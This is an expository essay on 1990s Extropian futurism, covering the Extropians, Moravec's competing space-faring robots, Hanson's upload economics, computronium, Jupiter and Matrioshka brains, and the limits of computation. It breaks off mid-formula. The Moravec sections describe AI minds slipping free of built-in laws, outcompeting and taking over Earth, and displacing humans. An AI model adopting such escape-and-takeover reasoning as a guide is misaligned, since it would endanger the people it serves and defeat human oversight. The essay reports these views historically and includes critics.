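# Cosmic expansion, computronium and frontier selection in 1990s futurism

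## Background: the people and the ideas they shared

During the 1990s a small circle of roboticists, economists, programmers and futurists argued about what advanced minds would do with the matter and energy of the universe. They meant intelligent machines, people who had turned themselves into machines, and the descendants of either. Their writing repeatedly describes such minds leaving Earth, spreading from star to star, and using whatever they reach, much of it as computing machinery. The discussion centred on a Californian movement whose members called themselves Extropians. Two of its main contributors, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Robin Hanson, stood somewhat apart from the movement. Some of the circle's ideas resurfaced later in arguments about the goals of artificial intelligence (AI).

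### The Extropians

The movement began with the magazine *Extropy*, whose first issue Max More and Tom Bell brought out in 1988. More, a philosophy student from Bristol who had changed his name from Max O'Connor, met Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, at graduate school in Los Angeles. Bell had coined the word "extropy" that January as an opposite to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Bell (1997), posting to the Extropians' mailing list as T0Morrow, recalled that he wanted a general word for movement towards greater information. The Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy* explains the word as a metaphor for whatever contributes to human flourishing, not as a real force. Extropians who predicted growth without limit therefore could not appeal to extropy as a law of nature, and needed other reasons.

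More and Bell went on to found the Extropy Institute, though the date is uncertain. The institute's *Next Steps* (2006), the letter that announced its closure, gives 1990, while *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives 1992. The aims More listed in *Extropy Institute information* (1997), a sheet for prospective members, included longer life, greater intelligence, artificial intelligence and moving off the planet. The magazine covered a similarly wide range of subjects. The contents page in the Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, from 1993, lists an essay by Moravec alongside articles on electronic cash and on computers built from molecular parts.

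The movement was tiny. When the journalist Jim McClellan visited for the *Observer* (*The Tomorrow People*, 1995), the Institute had about 360 paid-up members, and its office was a room upstairs in More's apartment. The magazine had several thousand subscribers, according to *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the movement. Most of the debate took place by e-mail on the Extropians list, which started in 1991 and had some 500 readers besides the members when McClellan wrote. Bostrom thinks the list was perhaps more important than anything else the Institute did. He admits that the quality of such discussions varied, "putting it mildly", but says the best were well ahead of anything in print. He writes as an insider, since he took part in these debates and helped to found a rival organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998.

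Most accounts describe the Extropians as libertarians, and the views of their leader, More, fit the label. He told McClellan that people pollute the oceans and the air because nobody has to pay to use them, and that private ownership would fix this. But he resisted making such opinions a test of membership. When Bostrom (1997) defined an Extropian on the list as a transhumanist who also favoured something like anarcho-capitalism, More objected that the movement's founding principles had never included that doctrine, and Bostrom withdrew the definition.

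The first conference, Extro 1, ran from 30 April to 1 May 1994 at the Sheraton hotel in Sunnyvale, California. In *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*, Whitaker (1994) invited Extropians, cypherpunks (campaigners for privacy through encryption) and "other fellow travellers" to a house party in nearby Cupertino the day before the conference. Four more conferences followed, the last in 2001, and the Institute closed in 2006, announcing that it had essentially completed its mission.

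### Moravec and Hanson

Hans Moravec, a principal research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, was the keynote speaker at Extro 1. His lecture, *The Age of Robots* (1994), appeared in the conference proceedings, which Max More edited. Several years earlier, More had reviewed Moravec's book *Mind Children* in the second issue of the magazine, according to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*. He had also printed Moravec's essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993). Moravec's picture of competing robots that spread through space reached the movement from outside, and he had other audiences. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in 1988, before the Institute existed, and in March 1993 he was one of four keynote speakers at a NASA-sponsored symposium on speculative, far-term ideas.

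Hanson came to economics late. He researched machine learning at Lockheed from 1984 to 1989 and statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993, then took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology. He wrote his 1998 model of colonization, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", while holding a postdoctoral position in health policy at Berkeley, and joined the economics department at George Mason University a year later. McClellan ranked him chief among the thinkers in the Extropian magazine. On his web page, Hanson says he has taken part in the mailing list since 1991 but does not sign on to "Extropianism" or any other "ism".

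The circle was more a place for argument than a school with a doctrine. In 1994, for instance, the magazine printed an e-mail debate between Hanson and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. According to the summary in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would arrive as suddenly as Drexler feared, and disliked the idea of building tiny robots to police everyone. The two men shared a set of technical assumptions that they hardly debated.

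### The technology they took for granted

The oldest of these assumptions was that a machine can build a copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how this could be done in the late 1940s. Self-copying seems to lead to an endless regress, because a machine that contains a plan of itself needs a plan that contains the plan, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using one coded description twice. A constructor first reads the description as instructions and builds the machine it specifies. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller places the duplicate inside the new machine, which can now repeat the process. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, von Neumann may also have been the first to speak explicitly, in a 1948 lecture, of machines that make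 machines more intelligent than themselves.

Later writers put such a machine on a spacecraft and called it a von Neumann probe. The probe flies to another star, mines an asteroid or a moon, builds copies of itself, and sends them to other stars. If every probe makes two more, the thirty-seventh generation numbers about 137 billion, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way on the lower estimates. Whoever launches the first probe has to build only that one, because the probes make the rest from local material.

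Drexler proposed a way to build such small and intricate things. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) was, as Bostrom notes, the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing, which the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated in a 1959 talk. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an online edition, Drexler (2023) contrasts bulk technology, which handles atoms in large masses to make anything from a flint blade to a silicon chip, with molecular technology, or nanotechnology, which would place atoms and molecules individually. The tool for this is the assembler, described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, a tape carries the instructions, and the arm moves each molecule into place, where a chemical reaction bonds it to the growing structure.

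An assembler that can build anything of this sort can build another assembler. The same survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describes a replicator of about a billion atoms, with arms that can each handle a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in under fifteen minutes. At that rate, forty doublings would take ten hours and turn one device into about 1.1 trillion. The growth ends when the chemicals in the surrounding bath run out. A similar limit applies at every scale, because anything that copies itself uses up material and can keep multiplying only where there is more.

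The Extropians were arguing about what to do with trillions of assemblers, although nobody had built one. The circle mostly assumed that someone eventually would. The chemist Richard Smalley maintained that non-biological assemblers were impossible. In 2005, Bostrom replied that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he conceded that little of the money then going into "nanotechnology" had anything to do with Drexler's machines.

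Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. Bostrom breaks it into three steps: scan a particular brain in sufficient detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and combine this with models of how each type of neuron behaves, then run the result on a powerful computer. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) imagined a gentler procedure in which the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon measures the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that imitates them. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and program, notices no difference, and lets the surgeon remove the tissue. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the mind is running on the machine.

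Philosophers dispute whether the person on the machine would be the same person, or a person at all, but this matters little for resources, because the practical consequences Moravec drew follow either way. A mind in the form of a program can run a thousand times faster than before, exist in several copies, and travel as a laser signal to any place with a computer waiting to receive it. Since it can run on any suitable hardware, turning more matter into hardware allows more minds, or faster ones. Uploads could therefore use a spare planet as hardware to think with, rather than as a place to live, as biological humans would.

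Hardware needs power, and the circle could borrow ideas about supplying it from astronomers. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than one part in two billion of that reaches the Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an old technical civilization would surround its star with orbiting collectors and use nearly all of its light. This arrangement is now called a Dyson sphere, although Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate objects, not a solid shell. If humanity's energy use rose by one per cent a year from its level in the 1990s, it would equal the Sun's entire output in a little over three thousand years.

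In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilization uses about as much power as humanity did at the time, some 4 × 10¹² watts, though later authors usually redefine it as one that uses all the sunlight reaching a planet. Type II uses the output of a whole star, and Type III that of a whole galaxy, around 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Kardashev wanted to know which radio signals astronomers might be able to detect, and power is a sensible measure for that purpose. But a society that grew wiser for a million years on a constant supply of energy would never move up the scale, so anyone who uses the scale to mean "more advanced" equates advancement with energy consumption.

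The last shared assumption was that nothing travels faster than light. Light takes a little over four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Probes moving at a tenth of that speed would need a million years to cross, plus the time spent building copies of themselves. That is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years. The same limit makes distant colonies hard to govern, since an order sent from one side of the galaxy would take 100,000 years to reach the other. Extropians sometimes toyed with exceptions, and Hanson wrote a short piece for the magazine in 1994 on how wormholes would change interstellar war. But More insisted to McClellan that Extropian ideas required no new physics, and the main arguments about expansion involve no faster-than-light travel.

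### Selection and goals

These assumptions are about what advanced minds could do, so predicting what they would do takes further argument. A few terms are useful for that argument.

A selection effect is a pattern that arises because only those who behave in a certain way remain to be counted, whatever most of the original group wanted. Suppose fifty people open cafés in a town. Some want to make money, some love cooking, and some just want company. Ten years later, nearly all the surviving cafés cover their costs, because the careless owners' cafés have closed. The remaining owners do run their businesses carefully, but their habits are poor evidence of what the original fifty wanted. A visitor who saw only the surviving cafés might wrongly decide that café owners are careful business people by nature.

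Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to minds in "If Uploads Come First", which *Extropy* published in 1994. He considered a future in which people learn to upload themselves before anyone builds human-level artificial intelligence. Copying a worker would then be fast and cheap, and Hanson expected evolution to strongly influence human values again. Uploads who think life is worth living even when it is hard or short would agree to more copying than others. They would eventually make up most of the population, and wages would fall as their numbers grew. This could happen without anyone intending it or changing their mind. The argument depends on cheap copying and on differences in what people will accept, and it fails if a government or cartel can limit the number of copies.

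The other distinction is between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. Someone saving for a trip to Japan wants the money only as a means, and has no reason to keep saving if an airline gives them the ticket. A miser wants the money itself and would keep saving even with a free ticket. An observer might be unable to tell the two apart for years. Similarly, a mind might want energy and matter for their own sake or for some other project, and the difference shows only when the project has all that it can use.

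Moravec ended *After Life* with a supercivilization "spreading outward from the sun, converting nonlife into mind." Almost the only reason he gave there for spreading was that knowledge might be more secure in databanks scattered through the universe. This instrumental reason would justify many backup copies, but hardly converting everything. Yet by the end of the decade, many people in and around the circle found it natural to think that any advanced intelligence would take ever more matter and energy. They had different kinds of reasons for thinking so, and an objection that defeats one may not affect another.

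## Moravec's competing robots

In *After Life*, almost the only reason Moravec gave for minds to spread was the safety of their databanks. By the early 1990s he had found a stronger reason, competition. He developed the argument mainly in "Pigs in Cyberspace" (written in 1992) and "The Age of Robots" (1993), and reused much of it in *Robot* (1999). His account begins with tax-paying robots on Earth.

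### From tax-paying companies to Exes

Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots, a decade apart, starting with reptile-like intelligence after 2000 and reaching human competence by about 2040. Robots would then do all the work, and fully automated companies would run industry. Efficient robots would not buy haircuts or concert tickets, so money would pile up in the companies while their human customers ran out of it. Moravec proposed that governments tax the companies and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age until it approached birth. Only humans would vote, and their main political task would be to protect their pensions.

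People would also control the companies from the inside. Moravec proposed building into each company's software a much longer version of the Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep robots obedient in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. This version might contain all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust rules. One part of the software would work out what the company could do, and a simpler part, containing the laws, would determine which outcomes it preferred. Such a company would not want to cheat, though he admitted that it might interpret the laws creatively until people had tuned them.

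Two pressures then push the companies into space. Large or dangerous plants on Earth attract high taxes. Ordinary goods are too cheap to earn much, so companies must keep inventing new ones, which takes enormous research projects. Both problems are easier to solve in space. A company sends a small robot colony to an asteroid, where it uses local material and sunlight to grow into a research station of almost any size. The station then sends its designs back to Earth.

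The station answers to a law-abiding parent company until the parent goes bankrupt. The station then has no customers, pays no tax and must look after itself. Moravec coined the word "Ex" for such a former company. In an interview with the journalist Charles Platt for *Wired* (*Superhumanism*, 1995), he described the result as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." An Ex still has its inbuilt laws, but they mostly concern humans and taxes, so they rarely apply far from both. It also keeps redesigning itself with no voters to check the changes, and the laws gradually wear away.

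The other Exes are former humans. Moravec thought a person who became an expandable robot would be too dangerous to keep on Earth. He proposed that anyone who wants to go beyond human limits should give up the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth in exchange for enough money to set up a homestead in space. These Exes have no built-in laws.

Voters could prevent much of this, for instance by requiring companies to shut down their stations before going bankrupt, or by refusing to let anyone become an Ex. But independent minds could arise in other ways. In Moravec's earlier essay *The Universal Robot*, robot servants slowly develop their own purposes as they take on more decisions. His argument about competition depends only on there being a number of independent minds in space, however they got there.

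### The competition argument

Moravec expected the Exes to vary enormously. Some would defend territory near the planets, some would leave for the stars, and some would die, by accident or deliberately. He never set out his reasoning about them as a formal argument, but it has roughly six steps:

1. Many independent minds live in space, where no authority makes them follow rules.
2. At least some of them want to grow, and growth uses matter, energy and room that others also want.
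3. Some minds improve faster than others, and a more capable mind can take over what a less capable one holds.
4. A mind that fails to keep up with its neighbours is therefore "likely to be eaten", and its matter, energy and useful ideas go to serve another mind's goals.
5. Even superintelligent minds foresee the results of redesigning themselves only dimly. Those that make big mistakes, or too many small ones, perish.
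6. The survivors found the next generations, which inherit whatever the survivors got right.

Moravec concludes that Darwinian selection remains "the final arbiter", even among minds that design themselves.

The argument depends on scarcity, though Moravec himself calls space limitless and writes that superintelligence could grow for a very long time before it made any mark on the galaxy. Fast growth can still make matter scarce around one star while the rest of the galaxy is empty, because the Exes start out close together and most of the room is far away. An Ex that began with a billion-tonne asteroid and doubled its mass every year would use up the asteroid belt in about 31 years and all the planets in about 51. In those 51 years, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would get only a little further than the nearest star.

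Moravec can predict a population of strong competitors even if only a few minds want growth. An Ex that would happily stay on one asteroid forever must defend itself or lose its home once an expanding neighbour wants that asteroid, so the minds still around a thousand years later are mostly ones that kept up. Because of this selection effect, Moravec doesn't have to assume that most minds want more resources, or that intelligence makes anyone want them.

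Scarcity leads to eating only if a neighbour's matter is worth more than the resources needed to take it. Moravec drew on a biological precedent in *Robot*, in a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). South America was once full of marsupials. When the isthmus of Panama rose, slightly more efficient placental mammals arrived from the north and eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to humans without attacking anyone, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until biological people could no longer afford to live. Taxes and other government intervention would delay this, perhaps for a long while.

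But outbidding works only against those who have to buy. An Ex that owns its asteroid and lives on sunlight can refuse every offer, so a neighbour has to persuade it, trick it or use force. Moravec thought war among robots would be rare because, as he told Platt, "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." If so, a mind only slightly behind its neighbours might survive for a very long time. It is likely to be taken over only if it falls so far behind that a stronger mind can do so with little loss. Moravec seems to assume that such gaps will open up, but he also describes the Exes trading inventions and design tips, which would tend to close them.

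Inheritance matters less for the first four steps. Elimination alone can leave a population of strong competitors, just as closures can leave a town with careful café owners. But the claim that selection keeps shaping minds over many generations needs inheritance, and the comparison with biology is weak on this point. Moravec says Exes will rebuild themselves more than they reproduce, and a mind that rebuilds itself may discard the trait that helped it survive.

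The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a similar point about companies in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). According to a summary of the essay, strong cumulative selection needs large differences in traits and in fitness, faithful copying over many generations, and frequent births. Companies do not meet these conditions. People design their complicated features, and bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work. Immortal minds that redesign themselves would seem to fit these conditions even less well.

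Selection could still remove minds whose designs fail badly, but it would be much less able to produce particular desires. An Ex that loves chess and an Ex that loves opera would do equally well if both guarded their territory and kept improving. Both would tend to get and hold resources, but each might value them only as a means.

### From taking territory to refining it

Early in the expansion, success depends on getting to new matter first. Moravec (1997), in *The Senses Have no Future*, compared this stage to a land rush, in which robots at the edge turn raw matter into machinery for further expansion. Behind the edge, each robot is surrounded by established neighbours, so it can grow only by pushing into their space or by getting more out of its own. In an interview with the artist Dike Blair, he likened the robots at the edge to frontiersmen and those inside to white-collar workers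 (Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*).

Moravec wrote that as the robots spread, undeveloped frontier would make up a smaller and smaller fraction of their territory. This follows from the geometry of a sphere. If the frontier is a layer one light year deep, it takes up about 27 per cent of a sphere with a radius of ten light years, but only 0.3 per cent of one with a radius of a thousand. Nearly all the robots end up in the interior, where they compete on how well they use the territory they already hold.

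Moravec thought that using matter well meant computing with it. A mind with nowhere to go gains little from rock, or even from an arm. The same atoms are more useful to it as computing hardware, because better thinking helps it invent, bargain and outwit its neighbours. So it converts its inert parts first, then its limbs and sense organs, and then makes the computing elements smaller and faster. A neighbour that does not do the same falls behind. Eventually the separate bodies link into one network where the minds move around as software, and the inhabited part of the universe becomes what Moravec called a cyberspace.

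Programs in this cyberspace form an economy, earning memory and processing time by selling their work to each other. Some convert undeveloped matter into hardware or design better hardware, while others act as agents, banks or artists. At this stage, a program can perish without being attacked by a predator. If it cannot pay for the hardware it runs on, it shrinks and disappears or merges with others, much as companies do now.

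Moravec estimated how many inhabitants such a network could store. He started from one human mind and added the body and surroundings that he thought it would need to stay sane:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| One human mind | 10¹⁵ bits |
| The same mind with a simulated body and surroundings | 10¹⁸ bits |
| A city of a million such people | 10²⁴ bits |
| Atoms in the solar system | 10⁵⁶ |
| Storage at 100 atoms per bit | 10⁵⁴ bits |
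| Cities in one solar system | 10³⁰ |
| Cities in a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | 10⁴¹ |
| Cities in a visible universe of 10¹¹ galaxies | 10⁵² |

Moravec printed 10⁵¹ for the last figure, but 10⁴¹ times 10¹¹ is 10⁵². The error doesn't affect his argument. More importantly, he assumes that the Sun could be taken apart, since it contains nearly all the atoms in the solar system. The planets alone contain about 10⁵⁴ atoms, enough for 10²⁸ cities, which is a million times the number of stars he gives for the visible universe. The calculation covers only storage, and running the cities would also take power and cooling.

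About 5.5 billion people were alive in 1993, equivalent to 5,500 of Moravec's cities. Putting another Earth's worth of people around every star in the visible universe would multiply that population by 10²², while refining the solar system alone would multiply it by about 10²⁶. On these figures, a civilization could gain far more by refining its own solar system than by settling the visible universe in the old way.

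Minds that refine their matter still have a reason to expand, because once they have refined it as far as physics allows, they can grow further only by getting more. In *The Senses Have no Future*, the cyberspace itself spreads outward, overtakes the robots at the frontier, and becomes a bubble that expands at nearly the speed of light. Refinement may delay the minds' need for more matter, but Moravec still has them convert everything they reach.

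### What restrains the competitors

Moravec's scenario involves more cooperation than the phrase "likely to be eaten" suggests. On Earth, much of it is compulsory. The companies' built-in laws include "police" clauses, which require them to act together against a rogue company, by refusing to deal with it or by using force. Antitrust clauses force any company that grows too large to break up. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to fix failures of the first, and that the system looked unstable. Moravec agreed that it was unstable and said everything would depend on how people created it.

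He also suggested extending the police clauses to defend the planet against Exes. But he expected minds in space to develop faster than Earth's regulated companies, and by 1997 he thought the robots guarding Earth would be helpless against the expanding cyberspace. The clauses therefore seem to give humans more time without changing what happens in the rest of the solar system.

Moravec thought the Exes' foresight would let them settle most conflicts without fighting, through surrender, compromise, joint venture or merger. In *After Life* he had suggested a negotiated merger with an alien civilization, if the two could translate each other's memories. Such deals spare the weaker party from violence, but after a surrender or merger its matter may still go to whoever can use it more intensively. Peaceful Exes could therefore convert the solar system as completely as warlike ones.

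Reputation might do more to protect the weak. Moravec estimated that a human can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, while an Ex could remember billions of others, as a credit bureau does. Exes are immortal and have a long time to meet again, so one known for cheating would lose many future partners. Moravec does not go this far, but if others also shunned anyone who attacked a peaceful neighbour, even a backward Ex might be safe. The threat of being shunned would be weaker at the frontier, where news takes years to arrive and an attack may have no witnesses.

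The last restraint is on how minds change. Because nobody can predict the results of altering basic values, Moravec expected Exes to divide their minds into a detailed design, which they would revise constantly, and a "constitution" of general principles, which they would seldom change and deliberately leave unquestioned. Former companies would probably keep much of corporate law in their constitutions, and former humans would probably remain decent.

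Constitutions also partly repair the argument's weakness over inheritance. They last through many redesigns, and one Ex can copy part of another's. Exes with more effective constitutions slowly become more common, so selection can act on the values that constitutions preserve. It is unclear which values selection would favour. Moravec lists contentment, aggressiveness and wanderlust among the traits whose long-term effects simulations would reveal only imperfectly. If contented minds lasted longer, selection could favour restraint.

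### Human displacement and Finney's objection

Moravec did not expect humans to do well in this competition. An uploaded person in cyberspace would carry a simulated body, like a deep-sea diver among dolphins, and would have to pay for the extra computing. To compete, the person would replace one part of the mind after another with programs bought from the AIs, until nothing human was left. People who stayed on Earth would not be safe permanently either. Moravec told Platt that the minds in space would eventually want the planet, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless." He added that they would probably recreate humans in simulations, out of interest in their origins and because it would take few of their resources.

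None of this dismayed Moravec, who had already described humanity's artificial offspring usurping it in *Mind Children* and denied that this meant oblivion. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes his explanation from *Robot* that intelligent machines will learn human skills and share human goals and values, so people can see them as the children of their minds. He told Platt that robots would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does.

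Moravec (1988), in *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction*, also argued from competition. He claimed that long-term survival forces everyone to change in directions they did not choose, because new competitors keep raising the standard in what he called a cosmic Olympic games. Eventually, the descendants of uploaded humans and pure machines would be indistinguishable, "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves." It therefore made no ultimate difference to him whether humans came along.

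This is hard to reconcile with what Moravec later wrote about constitutions. He hopes that Exes will behave well, which depends on a constitution keeping former humans decent for ages. If it can, then it matters who the first Exes are and what they value. But his argument that human displacement makes no difference assumes that competition wipes out every difference in origin, and in that case decency will last only where it helps its owner to survive.

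Many critics objected to the outcome. According to Platt, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Joy called the passage about the marsupials a textbook dystopia. Even a contributor to the Extropians list, writing in 2000, thought Moravec went further than other members, who accepted that humanity might become nonbiological but not necessarily that all present-day humans would die.

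A more direct challenge came from Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list. In May 2000 Hanson posted the passage about the cosmic games, which he said he especially liked. Finney (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, replied that life on Earth does not behave as Moravec described. Some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, and they live alongside others less than a million years old, so competition evidently does not force everything to change at the same speed or towards the same form. Finney suggested that an immortal might be able to choose not to adapt, and stagnate instead of perishing. It might even find a niche because of its stubbornness. He did not think Extropians would like the idea, and he expected those who chose to change to become unrecognisable to themselves anyway, though they would at least have chosen their own path.

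Hanson answered the next day that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago are still around, so the chance of reaching such a niche may be small. Because of this selection effect, Finney's ancient species are weak evidence of the odds a species faced at the start. Even a small chance, however, would count against Moravec's claim that an immortal could not hope to survive unchanged.

Moravec could give a stronger reply based on his account of refinement. An ancient species can last where newcomers have little use for its habitat or cannot exploit it much better. In a mature cyberspace, however, all matter is potential hardware that everyone can use. A mind that refuses to change occupies atoms that its neighbours could use for far more computation, and the gap widens as they improve. To survive, it would have to defend itself well enough that attacking it was not worthwhile, or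 its neighbours would have to agree to leave it alone.

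## Computronium and planet-sized computers

In Moravec's mature cyberspace, all matter is potential computing hardware. He said little about what the best hardware would be, how large one computer could usefully grow, or how it would shed heat. Others in the circle worked on these questions, mostly on the Extropians list. Their answers affect how much matter an advanced mind would have reason to take.

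### Where "computronium" came from

The word "computronium" came from outside the futurist movement. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus built machines to run cellular automata, grids of simple cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states. With suitable rules, such a grid can imitate a flowing liquid, a magnet or another computer. They called a material made of such cells "programmable matter". In his CV, Toffoli (2021) describes their CAM-8 machine, developed between 1987 and 1993, as an embodiment of the idea.

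The word "computronium" was in print by February 1990, in the *Science News* article "Computronium," whose headline called it "the 'element' that imitates." In August 1991, the journal *Science* published Ivan Amato's report "Speculating in Precious Computronium."

Eugene Leitl was using the word "computronium" on the Extropians list by November 1998, when another member asked whether he had coined it. Leitl (1998) replied by quoting a forthcoming book chapter by Margolus, *Crystalline Computation*. Margolus expected the most powerful computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical elements, each the size of a molecule. A small chunk of this material would have more memory and processing power than all the computers that existed when he wrote.

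List members soon forgot this history. When one asked for a definition in 2002, Robert Bradbury, a programmer who wrote more about giant computers than almost anyone else on the list, thought that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had invented the word on 18 May 1999. That was six months after Leitl's reply and nine years after the magazine item. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, asked whether anyone knew of an older use, though.

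By then, "computronium" had two senses. Toffoli and Margolus used it to mean a programmable material, while many Extropians used it to mean the best possible computer for a given amount of matter. Bradbury's post quotes Yudkowsky's definition in the second sense, which describes matter turned into an "optimized, maximally efficient computer". Yudkowsky added that a true Extropian would call this the natural state of matter.

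In the first sense, computronium is a useful product like silicon, and nobody has a reason to make more of it than they need. In the second sense, it is the arrangement of atoms that computes best, so a mountain's atoms would compute better if they were rearranged into it. This is a reason to convert the mountain only for someone who values the extra computing more than the mountain.

The second sense also assumes that one design is best, which may be true only for a particular task. Margolus wanted identical cells throughout, with all the variety in the program. Bradbury instead described special-purpose hardware that its owner would rebuild for each new problem, as long as rebuilding was worth the time and energy. The ideal design might also need elements too rare to build it in bulk. Bradbury doubted that anyone could find the best architecture without a theory of "what advanced intelligences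 want to think about."

### Jupiter brains

In August 1999 someone on the list asked where the phrase "Jupiter-sized brain" came from. The Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg traced it to the engineer Keith Henson, who had proposed turning the mass of Jupiter into hardware to run versions of himself. The joke was that nine out of ten people in the future would be Keith. Sandberg guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first to imagine a planet-sized mind.

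A Jupiter brain is a gigantic computer that could house software minds. It need not be as large as Jupiter or resemble a brain. It might hold one intellect spread over billions of processors, or a whole society living in virtual worlds. In a later article, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg explains that the name stuck in the early 1990s, when the Extropians were discussing such computers.

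Sandberg also wrote the most careful early study of such machines, "The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects". Hanson (1999) announced it to the list that December in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*. One of its designs, Zeus, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material, surrounded by a radiation shield. Communication links fill more than 99.9 per cent of its volume, although each processor connects directly to only a few others.

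### Matrioshka brains

Bradbury thought he had a better design, which he worked on from 1997 to 2000 and named the Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called the Jupiter brain obsolete because an object that size cannot use all the power of a star without melting. A Jupiter-sized computer that took in the Sun's entire output would need a surface temperature of about 18,000 kelvin to radiate the heat away, three times that of the Sun's surface.

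A Matrioshka brain spreads its computing over a series of shells around a star. Each shell is a swarm of separate orbiting computers, as in a Dyson sphere. The innermost shell collects sunlight, uses it to compute, and radiates its waste heat outward. The next shell runs on that heat and radiates at a lower temperature, and so on until the last shell is barely warmer than space. Bradbury estimated that a single shell might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, while several could use 80 or 90 per cent. He estimated the total computing capacity at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times that of the human population.

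The shells would need different materials because their operating temperatures would range from about 3,000 kelvin down to 10. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) listed titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon and high-temperature superconductors among the candidates. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, to limit how far messages had to travel. He expected radiators and cooling fluid to make up most of the mass, and the computers only a small part.

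Radiators on this scale need a great deal of matter, and the planets are the obvious source. Taking them apart requires little energy compared with what a star supplies. Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. Earth would take roughly a week of the Sun's output, and Jupiter about 170 years. Real machinery would waste much of the energy, and nobody would have the Sun's full output at the start. But collectors built from the first asteroids could power the mining of material for more collectors. In December 1999 Bradbury wrote that the step from using a planet's energy to using a star's would happen very quickly. Some Extropians objected to dismantling planets, but the energy required was not the main obstacle.

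### Erasing bits and avoiding erasure

Computers give off heat for many practical reasons, and most of them might yield to better engineering. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified a cost that would remain. To erase a bit, a machine must put it into a standard state, say 0, whether it was previously 0 or 1. Two possible pasts now lead to the same present. The laws of physics do not let that difference vanish, so it has to go into the surroundings as disorder, usually as heat. The minimum energy is

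E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Halving the temperature halves the price.

Landauer's minimum applies to erasing, and a computer can avoid most erasing. In *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Scientific American, 1985), Landauer and his IBM colleague Charles Bennett concluded that a step of logic seems to require no minimum energy. In reversible computing, the machine saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything.

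Bradbury emphasised that undoing a calculation takes time, and that the extra circuits make the machine larger, so signals take longer to cross it. Errors also limit the method, because cosmic rays and random thermal motion flip bits, and the machine cannot run backwards through a random event. It can move the damaged bits elsewhere, but must eventually erase them to reuse the memory. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković conclude that even civilizations at the edge of what physics allows would have to do some erasing.

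A reversible computer uses less energy for each step but needs more hardware and time, so its owner might want more matter even with plenty of power to spare. Margolus thought his crystals would work well in three dimensions because reversible cells do not have the usual trouble with heat. *Ultimate Theoretical Models*, a paper on nanocomputers, likewise argues that a reversible three-dimensional mesh of processors is the best design for a computer that can grow to any size.

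### Limits that hardly matter yet

Hans Bremermann's and Jacob Bekenstein's limits also came up often on the list and were easy to confuse with Landauer's. On 2 December 1999, Bradbury attributed the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to Bremermann and Bekenstein's work, then later corrected himself and credited Landauer.

Bremermann's limit concerns speed. A computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. The Bekenstein bound concerns storage. Sandberg's glossary, reproduced by the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, defines it as the most information that a sphere containing a given energy can hold. For a sphere of radius R and total energy E, the bound in bits is

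I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

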